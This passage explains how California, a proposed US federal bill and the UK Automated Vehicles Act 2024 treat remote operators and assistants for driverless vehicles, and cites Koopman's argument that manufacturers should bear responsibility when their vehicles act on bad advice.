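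California's rules for testing driverless vehicles focus more on the company's preparations. They require a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, and an operator training programme, but not German-style approval for each manoeuvre. In 2025 the state proposed more detailed rules for remote drivers and assistants. At federal level, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on remote assistants' location and qualifications, transmission delays and reporting.

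Koopman would also make manufacturers responsible when their vehicles act on bad advice. He warns that blaming the assistant instead would create another moral crumple zone.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A vehicle could receive Waymo's request-based assistance and still count as autonomous, but not if a remote safety driver were watching it, ready to brake. The Act also provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no one in charge inside the vehicle, and leaves the details to regulations. Assistants who only answer requests could not fulfil that responsibility alone, because a car does not send a request about a problem it has not detected.
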